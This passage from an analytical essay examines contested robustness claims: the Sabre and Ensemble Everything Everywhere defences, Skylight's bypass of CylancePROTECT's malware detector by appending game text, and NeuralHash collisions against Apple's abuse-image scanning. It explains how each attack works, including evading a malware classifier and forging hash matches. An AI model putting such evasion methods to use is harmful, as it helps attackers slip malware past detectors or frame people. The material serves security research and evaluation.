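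The restriction would not even have excluded the first break, in which Carlini used the builders' own attack from their repository with one line corrected. To exclude it, the builders would have had to say that Sabre was meant to withstand the paper's attacks only as the faulty code ran them.

Builders of defences have a legitimate grievance about how others judge their work. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that because so many defences have failed, reviewers now expect near perfection and often suspect weak testing without evidence, while they judge attack papers less strictly. Attackers also sometimes overreach, and the builders of another defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, successfully objected to an attack that exceeded the agreed limit. Sabre's case was different because its builders' own graphs contained evidence of weak testing, and the reviewers still accepted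 the paper.

### The cost of each new version

A builder who releases a new version can immediately repeat the old claim. The claim stands until someone takes the time to break the new version, and the process repeats if the builder responds with another.

The work was less lopsided in Sabre's case than that may suggest. The builders rewrote some 300 lines in May, and Carlini needed to disable only one, but finding it took skill he had spent years acquiring. By his own count, he had broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. The difference in how long each side waited was much greater. Around nine weeks passed between the second attack and the code that was supposed to stop it, and Carlini broke that code within days of receiving it.

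An attacker also has little to gain from a second or third test of the same defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at once and draw a general lesson from them. Breaking the fourth version of one defence does even less for a researcher's career. Carlini was surprised that dozens of people weren't racing to break defences from the leading security conferences, and offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one before he did.

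Old code adds to the work of testing a defence. For the same study, the researchers selected 211 varied papers on defences that came with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not work after a few hours of effort, usually because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, and the researchers could reproduce the defences from 46 papers. They stress that this does not mean the other papers were wrong. Still, a sceptical reader may lose a day trying to run the code before beginning an attack.

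Sabre's revisions each got an independent test because one volunteer kept going. No rule limited how many times the builders could revise the defence before withdrawing the claim, or specified who had to test each revision. Conference reviewers assess a paper once, before publication, and the programme chairs could not or did not make the builders produce the missing code. Without a correction, the original claim still circulates. The automatically generated page about the talk includes an AI-written review that calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense".

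Automated attacks might make retesting easier. In March 2025 the best AI agent in the *AutoAdvExBench* study succeeded 21% of the time against real defences. Another agent succeeded 75% of the time against simplified versions written for teaching but 13% of the time against the real ones, so messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Language models have improved considerably since, so a retest probably takes less work now. Easier attacks would have made no difference to Sabre between late March and late May 2024, because the builders had not released the code that they said would stop the second break.

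## Ensemble Everything Everywhere, 2024–2025: an attack that exceeded the agreed limit

In November 2024 four researchers announced that they had broken a new defence for image classifiers. Less than three weeks later, one of the defence's builders found a mistake in the attack code that had let it alter images by up to twenty times the agreed limit. The attackers, who included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the most experienced people in the field, accepted that he was right.

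The defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, is not a detector. As with Sabre, its builders measured robust accuracy.

### The defence and the limit

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined two ideas. First, they showed the classifier several versions of each image at once, stacking copies that were 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and adding random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour to each. They compared this to the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye. They tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

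Their second idea uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attacker altered a picture of a dog so that the whole network labelled it a car, most of the intermediate layers still responded to it as a dog. The builders therefore took a prediction from each layer and combined them with a method called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no single layer or category dominates, then takes the median or a score at some other fixed rank. They avoided averaging because one extreme score can dominate an average. Suppose five layers each give "dog" a score of 5, four of them give "car" a score of 1, and the attacker pushes the fifth layer's score for "car" up to 30. The average for "car" is then 6.8, so "car" would win, but the median is still 1, so "dog" wins.

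Digital images usually store the brightness of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and under the standard limit of 8/255, the attacker may change each number by at most 8. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, which people should hardly notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, combines this limit with a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan used both. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. When they also trained the classifier on altered images, these rose to about 78% and 51%, which they said beat the best previous results by 5 and 9 percentage points. In an August 2024 essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort added that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less computing.

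AutoAttack was not designed for this defence, so a good score against it did not show how the defence would fare against an adaptive attack. The builders could hardly have excluded such attacks from their claim, because they say in their introduction that they want a model that agrees with human judgement even when "active, motivated attackers" are trying to undermine it.

### How the attack exceeded the limit

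In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) argued that much of the defence's apparent strength came from gradient masking, which had also misled Sabre's builders. They reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to near zero.

Their attack ran in rounds. Within each round, a standard search changed the pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error, and after every step the code trimmed any change larger than 8/255. But the code measured the change from the image at the start of the round, and each new round started from the image that the previous one had already altered. The attacker therefore got a fresh allowance every time. If x₀ is the original image and xₖ the image after round k, the code ensured that

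max |xₖ − xₖ₋₁| ≤ 8/255,

where the maximum is over all the values in the image. This guarantees only that after n rounds

max |xₙ − x₀| ≤ n × 8/255.

The default was 20 rounds, so the total change could reach 160/255. The correct procedure is to trim every change relative to x₀.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, replicated the code and measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. He also shows an obviously distorted image that the attack had changed by about 83/255, roughly a third of the full range.

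A classifier's failure under such changes is almost no evidence of how it performs at 8/255. From the sixteenth round on, the attack could change pixels enough to turn any image a uniform middle grey. Carlini used the same point to argue that Sabre's graph was impossible.

### The correction

Fort, the defence's first author, wrote the note alone, so an interested party was once again disqualifying an attack. But anyone with an original image and its altered copy could check his claim by subtracting one from the other and seeing whether any value had changed by more than 8. He also printed lines of the attack code and explained the error. The main obstacle to an outside check was that the attackers' code was in a private repository when Fort examined it.

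Jie Zhang, the attack paper's first author, confirmed the error by email on 10 December. Two days later Fort posted about it publicly and asked what he should do, since the paper was already out and someone had quoted it on OpenReview, a website where researchers review conference submissions. Tramèr replied within ten minutes. In his post (floriantramer.bsky.social, 2024), he called the error "an unfortunate mistake" and apologised for it, but said that the paper's conclusions "don't change drastically". He said that a transfer attack, which uses images designed to fool another model, still showed significant gradient masking, and that robust accuracy was at most "in the 15% range".

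Zhang and colleagues published a corrected paper on 4 February 2025, under the milder title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. With the attack kept within the agreed limit, they reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, close to what Tramèr had estimated in December. They acknowledged the bug, thanked Fort, and wrote that attacks need testing too. They still thought the defence's robustness had been overstated.

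### What survived

| Source of the figure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Within 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024 | about 72% | about 48% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2024 | near zero | near zero | No |
| Fort, January 2025 (preliminary) | not given | over 20% | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2025 | 11% | 14% | Yes |

The two corrected figures for CIFAR-100 are compatible because they concern different models. According to Fort, the attackers tested a demonstration version from a quick public notebook, while he used a much stronger one that drew on all 54 layers of a larger network. This may also explain why the attackers' starting figure for CIFAR-10 was 62% rather than the advertised 72%, though the builders' paper describes several versions and the difference could have another cause.

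Fort's figure is the weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. He calls it preliminary, and he got it by attacking his own defence. A better attack might lower his 20% to 14% or less, and could lower the attackers' figures too.

The defence's 11% on CIFAR-10 is barely better than guessing, which would score 10% with ten categories. Its 14% on CIFAR-100 shows some resistance to attack, since guessing among 100 categories would score 1%, but it is less than a third of the claimed 48%.

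The original claim therefore held only in part, and only on the harder set of images. For the version that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the claim to rival the best defences at 8/255 did not hold. Fort seems to have accepted some of this. In the note he says that the defence "shows some vulnerability" to attacks within the limit and that its robustness is "non-trivial", and he does not repeat the figure of 48%. The abstract on the defence's workshop page at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, still reports the original 72% and 48% for *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Those figures are accurate as scores against AutoAttack, but a reader of that page would not learn that an adaptive attack had lowered them.

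The attackers also had to concede that they were wrong to say the defence had almost no robustness. They were right that it was much weaker than advertised, but their first experiment could not have established either claim.

### Why this objection was fair

Fort was arguing that the attack was out of scope, as Sabre's builders did when they told Carlini that their defence was meant only for the attacks in their paper. Fort's argument was much better. "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" had stated the limit in its abstract three months before the attack, and the attackers had meant to obey it, but their code applied it to the wrong image. Both sides therefore already agreed on what counted as a break, and only had to settle whether this attack was one.

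His objection excluded changes larger than 8/255 but no method of finding smaller ones, so Zhang and colleagues could fix their code and attack the defence again. Their second attempt removed most of the claimed robustness. Sabre's builders, by contrast, proposed a restriction that would have excluded every new attack, however small the changes to the image.

An objection can be this clear only if the builder has stated the relevant part of the claim precisely. If Fort and Lakshminarayanan had promised robustness to "small" changes, the attackers could have argued that 30/255 was small, and arithmetic would not have settled the dispute.

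### A less secure objection in the same note

Fort also questioned whether every attack within 8/255 should count as a success. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two images he had altered within that limit. The model had changed its answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other. Choosing from a short list of categories, most of the audience gave the same wrong answers as the model. Fort concluded that some supposedly successful attacks change what an image looks like, and that researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness.

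Fort may be right about some images. If people also see a road in an altered picture of a house, it seems wrong to count the classifier's answer as an error. But two pictures, which Fort chose himself, are very little evidence, and a short list of answers makes people more likely to give the same answer as the model. He writes that such cases are "not infrequent" but gives no rate. The finding is also in some tension with his August essay, where he wrote that he did not think small changes could, in general, make a person mistake one object for another.

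This objection would add a condition to the measure of success that the builders had not stated when they reported their figures. They had, however, already proposed in their paper that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. That hypothesis could be proved false as long as all successful attacks count. If researchers discounted every successful attack that looked meaningful to people, the hypothesis would become close to true by definition, like the formula that Lakatos's pupils protected by redefining "polyhedron".

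Fort does not recalculate the defence's accuracy with the ambiguous images removed, and he presents the idea as a suggestion for future benchmarks. To use it fairly, researchers would have to fix the procedure in advance. They could show a random sample of altered images to people who did not know the model's answers, let them choose from all the categories, and count an attack as successful only if most people still gave the original label. That would be a reasonable test, but a defence's score on it would not be comparable with the 48% the builders reported under the old rule.

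### Errors and incentives on the attacker's side

Attackers, like builders, have a reason to want a particular result. Researchers can usually publish an attack only if it succeeds. Breaking a single defence may earn them little credit, but still more than failing would.

The incentive can affect which mistakes they find. A competent attacker whose attack unexpectedly fails will suspect a bug and look for it, but has less apparent reason to look when the attack reduces accuracy to near zero, especially since so many earlier defences have failed. Bugs that weaken an attack are therefore more likely to be found before publication than bugs that strengthen it. Builders have the opposite problem, because a bug that weakens their test attacks makes their defence look better. The first error in Sabre's test code was of that kind.

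Nothing in the exchange suggests that Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem and ignored it. The mistake was easy to miss because the function that enforced the limit worked correctly and only the loop around it was wrong. Fort had a stronger motive to check the total change, and he found the error when he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code. A builder with a stake in the result can therefore be a useful critic of an attack, if others can verify the findings.

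Fort had no obvious authority to report his finding to. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences lack robust processes for correcting errors in published research, and proposes that they create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing principles. This would give both attack papers and corrections like Fort's a reputable venue. It might also increase the reward for announcing a break. It would do little for researchers who attack a defence competently but fail, unless the track accepted those results too.

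Attackers could guard against this error with less effort by publishing their altered images alongside the originals, so any reader could check how large the changes were.

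## CylancePROTECT, 2019: three descriptions of one bypass

The disputes so far were between researchers, but this one involved a company with customers to reassure. CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product sold to businesses, and outsiders broke its malware detector in July 2019. BlackBerry had bought the product's builder, Cylance, for $1.4 billion earlier that year. Cylance promoted the product for its artificial intelligence, which it said could detect malicious files two years before anyone had written them.

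The attackers were Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney. They and Cylance published conflicting accounts of the bypass. A third account came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that catalogues software vulnerabilities and helps get them fixed.

### How the detector scored a file

Traditional antivirus programs look for signatures, pieces of code or data known from particular malware, so their makers must keep sending out new ones. Cylance instead trained a neural network on malicious and harmless files. In Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), its chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said the company used about a billion files and retrained the network only about every six months.

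Ashkenazy and Zini worked out the scoring by taking the software apart, as they describe in Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). The program measures many properties of a file, such as its date stamp and the number of its sections, and converts them into a list of 7,000 numbers, called features. Three tables of weights, W₁, W₂ and W₃, then reduce the list x to 256 numbers, to another 256, and finally to one:

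score = f(W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁ x))),

where f stands for a simple curved function that the program applies after each step. The score runs from −1 for the most malicious files to +1 for the most harmless, and the product's log shows it multiplied by 1,000.

A second mechanism could override the network's score. It compared each file's features with a few dozen reference points for known families of programs, and allowed or blocked any file that was close enough to one of them. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added this mechanism to correct mistakes quickly. One of the reference points was named after a popular online game.

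Disguising malware as the game would have meant matching thousands of features. But many of the network's own features depended on the text inside a file, and the researchers suspected that the network had also learned to give higher scores to files containing text from programs like the game. They bought the game, copied text from it and added the text to a slightly altered copy of the hacking tool Mimikatz. The file's score rose from −852 to 999, and its malicious code still ran.

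Statisticians call this kind of problem a confound. The game's text was apparently a good sign of a harmless file in the training data, but it did not make a file harmless. Tests on ordinary files cannot reveal the difference, because in those files the text and harmlessness go together. But an attacker can add the text to malware without changing what the malware does, because the program never uses it. Spammers had long exploited the same weakness by padding their messages with innocent words. Ashkenazy thought the bias came from Cylance's attempts to stop the detector flagging games, and Permeh conceded that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of features learned from harmless files.

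### The three accounts

Skylight Cyber reported on 18 July that the method had worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security. In their best variant, the researchers added the text several times and got 340 of 384 other malicious files (88.54%) past the detector. Adding it once worked on about 84%, according to Vice. The researchers called their method a universal bypass.

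The same day, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed an issue that "can be leveraged to bypass the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July the company said that the issue allowed a bypass of "one of the anti-malware components", only "in certain circumstances", and was "not a universal bypass as reported". SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* prints the two statements one after the other, which makes the change from "the" to "one of the" easy to see.

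The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* on 1 August 2019. In it, Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder reported the success rates from both sides, included a statement from Cylance and added their own assessment.

| | Skylight Cyber | BlackBerry Cylance | CERT Coordination Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the bypass | Almost any malicious program | One component, in certain circumstances | Most known malicious files |
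| Success rate | 88.54% of 384 files at best | 50% in internal tests | About 85% as reported, 50% according to Cylance |
| After the patch | Home edition still open in September; business edition unverified | "Fully remediated" | Similar weaknesses almost certainly remain |

### No advance notice

Cylance learned of the bypass only when it was about to become public. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and give it time to prepare a fix. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that he and Zini "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". He also told Integris, an IT firm that used and liked Cylance's products, that they had protected customers by withholding the details needed to reproduce the bypass. They gave Cylance those details after publication.

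The distinction between a vulnerability and a passive bypass is a weak reason for not warning Cylance before publishing, because customers were exposed either way and Cylance could have used the extra days. Cylance called the problem a vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible", although he granted that Skylight had a point about the product. Skylight acted more like academics who attack machine-learning systems. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, expect conflict between those academics and the security profession because the academics tend to publish without warning the people who build or use the systems.

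Cylance responded quickly, although it had no warning. By 21 July it had changed the scoring on its own servers, and it promised new software for customers' computers within days. Sabre's builders, who had only a research prototype to repair, took about nine weeks to answer Carlini's second attack.

### "Not a universal bypass"

Skylight had explained that "universal" meant a simple method that would work on almost any malicious program. Its researchers had got past antivirus products before, but each time they had needed skill and effort to disguise one particular file. This time the same block of text worked on hundreds of files. They did not claim to have beaten other companies' products, and Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the effect on those products would depend on how heavily they relied on AI.

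Cylance never gave its own definition of a universal bypass. If it meant one that works on every file, its objection was right, because the detector still caught 44 of the 384 files even in Skylight's best variant. But the objection does little to support the claim that the detector could recognise malware. A detector that misses 340 known malicious files after someone has pasted text onto them has failed badly, whatever the method is called. The phrase "certain circumstances" does not limit the failure much either, because the only circumstance BlackBerry Cylance described was the manipulation of a specific type of feature, which is how the bypass works.

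### From the model to the whole product

Cylance called the neural network one component among several, which moved the argument from the detector Skylight had broken to the product around it. The company listed memory defence, script control and device control, which were all part of CylancePROTECT, and two further offerings, CylanceOPTICS and CylanceGUARD. Permeh also told Vice that the product used signatures and hand-written rules, though the AI took precedence.

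There is a good argument for judging the whole product, because customers want to know whether malware will harm their computers. Another layer may still stop a file that fools the network if the file tries to do something suspicious. The layers were real, and Cylance named them. Apple, by contrast, defended its image-matching system NeuralHash in 2021 partly by citing a second check whose workings it kept secret.

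Skylight had partly anticipated the argument. Ashkenazy and Zini ran modified files on virtual machines with Cylance active, and no other layer stopped them. But they did not report how many files they ran or which optional protections were on. According to Integris, Cylance advised customers after the bypass to set memory protection and script control to block threats, which suggests that some had not done so. A fully configured installation might therefore have stopped some of the files.

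Cylance could have settled this by running the modified files against the complete product and publishing how many got through, but it published no such figure. The advertised ability to predict malware years ahead was a claim about the AI, so detections by other layers could not support it, even if those layers had caught every file. A company may reasonably say that its product is safer than its weakest part, but it then needs a detection rate for the whole product, and customers should no longer take the earlier praise of the model at face value.

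### The company's own success rate

Cylance told CERT/CC that the bypass had worked 50% of the time in its internal tests. CERT/CC did not record how many files the company had used, where they came from or how it had modified them. Skylight gave more detail, including the names of the top ten programs and the size of the larger sample, but its files came from online repositories and were not a random sample of the malware in circulation.

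Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless Cylance tested very few files. For a random sample of 384 files with a success rate of 84%, the usual margin of error is about four percentage points. The two sides probably used different files, different ways of adding the text or different versions of the detector. Any of these differences would allow both figures to be true.

Spring and Householder did not choose between the figures, writing that "either way, attacker effort to find a successful bypass would be low". Their conclusion seems right. An attacker with four different malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Skylight had also found a way to run the scoring engine on its own computer, and an attacker who did the same could discard the failures before sending anything to a victim. Halving the success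 rate would matter much more if each failure had consequences for the attacker.

### Whether the patch was a cure

Cylance added controls to detect tampering with features, adjusted the network so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It told CERT/CC that the vulnerability was "fully remediated".

The CERT Coordination Center agreed that the patch should stop Skylight's particular text and make similar attacks harder to find. But Spring and Householder thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". They could not tell whether the patch stopped all similarly easy methods, so they recommended using other protections alongside it. Cylance had dealt with the confound that Skylight found by removing the known features, but the network still classified files by features that correlated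 with harmlessness in its training data, and others might be just as easy to fake.

Spring and Householder inferred this from the structure of the network rather than from a test. The network resembled others that researchers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. They acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such deception harder. A malicious file has to keep working after the attacker changes it, which rules out many changes that would be harmless in a photograph. Still, Skylight had just shown that at least one easy change was left. In a general note of March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center said it knew of no specific practical solution for networks trained in the standard way. It recommended training on attack examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

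Spring, Householder and two colleagues later distinguished a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less damaging. By those definitions, Cylance had fixed the use of certain features and mitigated the underlying weakness. BlackBerry Cylance was more cautious in its public post than in its statement to CERT/CC. In the post, it described machine-learning models as "living models" that need periodic retraining, and expected people to keep looking for ways around them. The official record would have been more accurate if it had repeated that caution.

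Removing features can also cost accuracy, because a feature that attackers can fake may still be useful on ordinary files. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a simple way to weigh this. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that attacks give the robust model no more trouble than other cases do, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model is then worth having, leaving aside the cost of training it, if

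z < A × p.

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of cases, a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points is acceptable. In malware detection, a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm, which would justify a larger loss. Cylance's customers could not make this rough calculation because the company did not say how the patch had changed the detection rate on unmodified malware or the false positive rate. Ashkenazy had raised the same concern, saying that if the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms, removing it without bringing them back "can't be that simple".

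### What a neutral record could settle

The CERT/CC note included both success rates, Cylance's claim of a complete repair and the reasons for doubting it, so readers did not have to rely on either party's summary. But CERT/CC had not run its own tests, and the note therefore did not show which rate was right or whether the new version would withstand a fresh attack. Cylance supplied the only description of the patch.

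The record had less practical effect than it might have had, because CERT/CC entered "None" under CVE, the numbering system that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Spring and colleagues explain that many commercial scanning tools and US government patching rules rely on CVE numbers. Under the rules for issuing these numbers, anything a product's owner considers a vulnerability must count as one, but the issuing body can still decide that something is a vulnerability if the owner disagrees.

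### Testing the patched product

In September, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) reported that it had asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to check the latest version of CylancePROTECT. SE Labs collected common and damaging malware, modified it with Skylight's techniques and some additional ones, and found that the product's machine-learning features detected every variation. This was a better test than replaying Skylight's original files, and it tested the component that Skylight had broken instead of relying on the product's other layers.

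Cylance's summary left out details needed to judge how much the SE Labs test proves, above all the number of files. If SE Labs had tested ten randomly chosen variations and the product had caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 400 variations, the limit would be below 1%. Cylance also didn't say whether SE Labs had studied the internals of the new version, as Skylight had done with the old one. If it hadn't, the test was probably not a fully adaptive attack.

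SE Labs was a separate company, but Cylance had commissioned the test and reported its result. Asia Pacific Security Magazine's *SE Labs test shows CylancePROTECT identifies and blocks threats* describes an earlier SE Labs test of the product's ability to predict malware. Cylance sponsored that test and chose the models, though SE Labs found and checked the malware independently. Testers without such an arrangement had once struggled to get the product. AV-Comparatives (2016) reported that it and another laboratory, MRG Effitas, had found it "nearly impossible" to buy a licence and finally gained access through a third party. By 2019 the product was easier to get, and Ashkenazy gave the easy download as one reason for choosing it.

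On 7 September, when its researchers spoke at a conference in Sydney, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition, SmartAV, seven weeks after the original disclosure. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not verify this and asked readers with access to test it. Cylance's "fully remediated" claim was therefore wrong if it covered all the company's antivirus products. The SE Labs result supports a narrower claim about CylancePROTECT alone, but only for Skylight's method.

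Skylight also published the list of text that day, while saying that home users were still exposed. In July Ashkenazy had defended the lack of notice by saying the details were secret, which was no longer true.

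## Apple's NeuralHash, 2021: the tested version and the undisclosed second check

Cylance answered its critics in 2019 by pointing to other layers of its product. Apple gave a similar answer two years later, after outsiders fooled part of its proposed system for finding images of child sexual abuse. But before the attack, Apple had already described the layer it pointed to and its purpose. Outsiders had no access to that layer or to the final version of the system, so they could not check whether Apple's answer was true.

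### How the system would have worked

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, according to DW's *Apple's new anti-child sex abuse imagery tech* (2021). Companies such as Google and Microsoft already searched for known abuse images on their own servers. Apple wanted to begin the search on the customer's iPhone, checking only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service.

A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a code of 96 ones and zeros, known as a perceptual hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a perceptual hash should stay the same if someone shrinks a photo or makes it black and white, so that copies can be recognised. The system would look only for known abuse images, whose hashes would come from child-safety organisations, including the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).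 Apple did not train NeuralHash to recognise abuse in new pictures.

In its threat model review, Apple (2021) describes four steps:

1. The phone compares the photo's code with an encrypted database and uploads the result in a form that neither the phone nor Apple can read.
2. Once an account has more than a set number of matches, initially 30, Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results. Each contains a reduced version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy.
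3. The servers check those copies with a second perceptual hash, which Apple did not disclose.
4. If the second hash confirms the matches, an Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, the employee disables the account and reports it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

### One in a trillion

Apple compared 100 million harmless photographs with the codes of NCMEC's images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times higher, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It set the threshold at 30 matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

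The calculation is easy to reproduce if false matches are independent. An account with N photos should have λ = N × 10⁻⁶ false matches on average, and the probability of at least 30 is

P = Σ λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, …

For a library of five million photos, λ is 5 and P is about 3 in 100 trillion, well below Apple's limit. But false matches may not be independent. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis, who warned that if one photo in a burst of near-identical shots falsely matched, several others could too.

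The calculation also doesn't account for someone who causes false matches on purpose. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, pointed this out before anyone had published the code, in Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Apple nevertheless promised in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that neither errors nor attacks would cause innocent people to be reported to NCMEC. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would have to fool NeuralHash, the second hash and the human reviewer.

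### The collision

A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3, an existing version of the iPhone's software, and rebuilt it in Python (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). He published it on 18 August according to Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*, or on 17 August according to The Verge, as quoted by OSNews. Within hours, Cory Cornelius produced a collision, two different images with the same code.

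Apple had said in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), its overview of the plan, that NeuralHash would give different images different codes. The collision showed that this was not always true. It was harmless in itself, but the same technique might let someone frame an innocent person with ordinary-looking pictures that matched codes in the database. By early September, a website was showing kitten pictures that someone had altered to match the code of a dog picture.

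A real attacker would have needed at least one code from the database, more than 30 matching pictures, and a way to get them into the victim's iCloud library. Apple had encrypted the database, but anyone who possessed a known abuse image could compute its code with NeuralHash, as Rescorla explained in Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*

Apple told Vice that Ygvar's code was a generic version, not the final one, and that a second, non-public algorithm would check the results once an account had passed the threshold. It also said it had never intended NeuralHash to be secret. Apple told reporters on a call that it had designed the system with collisions in mind.

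### Whether Apple had already described the second check

In *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubted that the second check had been part of the original design, because the original specification did not discuss it. Apple's overview partly supports him, since it describes the threshold and the human review but no second hash.

However, Apple had described the second hash in its threat model review. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) and SlashGear's *Apple CSAM Detection Failsafe System Explained* both covered the review on 13 August, four or five days before the collision. Apple said the second hash was meant to reject innocent images that someone had altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. Cornelius's collision was a step towards that attack.

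Apple's written claim included the second check before the collision, so Apple did not invent the check in response to it. Apple may have added the check after the first wave of criticism, or it may have left it out of its early documents. Sabre's builders, by contrast, produced their rounding component only after Carlini had broken the first version.

### "Not the final version"

The first half of Apple's reply was plausible, because Ygvar had taken the code from iOS 14.3 and Apple planned to launch the system in an update to iOS 15. Breaking an early version does not prove that the released one will fail, but Apple gave no reason to expect the final version to resist collisions. Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that he expected collisions in whatever version Apple activated, though he acknowledged that Apple might change the function first.

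Rescorla explained that a small change would probably not be enough, because perceptual hashes give similar images similar codes. An attacker can therefore alter a picture gradually, keeping the changes that bring its code closer to the target. Rescorla was not sure that anyone could design a perceptual hash without this weakness.

Apple's reply also fitted poorly with its promise that security researchers could verify NeuralHash because the code would be part of the iPhone's software. In August 2021, the only version they could inspect was one Apple said was not final. The launch would have solved this by putting the final code on every iPhone.

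### A check that only Apple could test

Outsiders still could not have inspected the second hash after launch, because it would have run only on Apple's servers. Apple had a good reason for secrecy, since someone who knew both hashes might be able to make an image that fooled both. The second hash was partly the kind of secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows, because Apple could replace it without changing anyone's phone, as Rescorla noted, and an attacker would have had few chances to query it. But it was an entire algorithm, not a small key, and Apple published no evidence of how well it worked.

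The second hash's value depended on whether it made different mistakes from NeuralHash. If both functions relied on similar features of an image, a picture that fooled one might well fool the other. Rescorla suggested that Apple publish statistics on the overlap, which it could have done without revealing the design. For example, it could have reported how many of 1,000 deliberate NeuralHash collisions the second hash also accepted.

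Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a computer vision company, used CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, as a substitute for Apple's undisclosed second check. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, CLIP could tell the colliding images apart. This makes Apple's answer more believable, but Dwyer did not test Apple's own hash, and he tried only one pair of images, which Cornelius had not designed to fool CLIP.

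Secrecy was normal in this field. Caudill (2021) notes that Dropbox reveals almost nothing about how it scans customers' files, and that companies fear that disclosure would help offenders avoid detection. A trusted outsider could have tested the second hash in confidence, and Apple told its retail staff that an independent auditor would review the system. However, Apple publicly described the audit as a check that the database contained only the codes it should.

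### How much harm a collision could do

Security researchers disagreed about how much the secret check mattered. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute told Vice that attackers could only annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images until the company filtered them out. Rescorla also thought the collision changed little, but warned that human review would work less well if reviewers had to examine huge numbers of pictures.

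Hector Martin, a security researcher whose comments Tsai collected, was more worried. He imagined police sending someone more than 30 colliding pictures, then demanding the data those pictures had unlocked from Apple. But Apple's design would unlock only reduced copies of the matching photos, so the police would mostly get back their own pictures. Martin also questioned how far people could trust Apple's reviewers, a concern that is harder to dismiss because the last safeguard depended on them.

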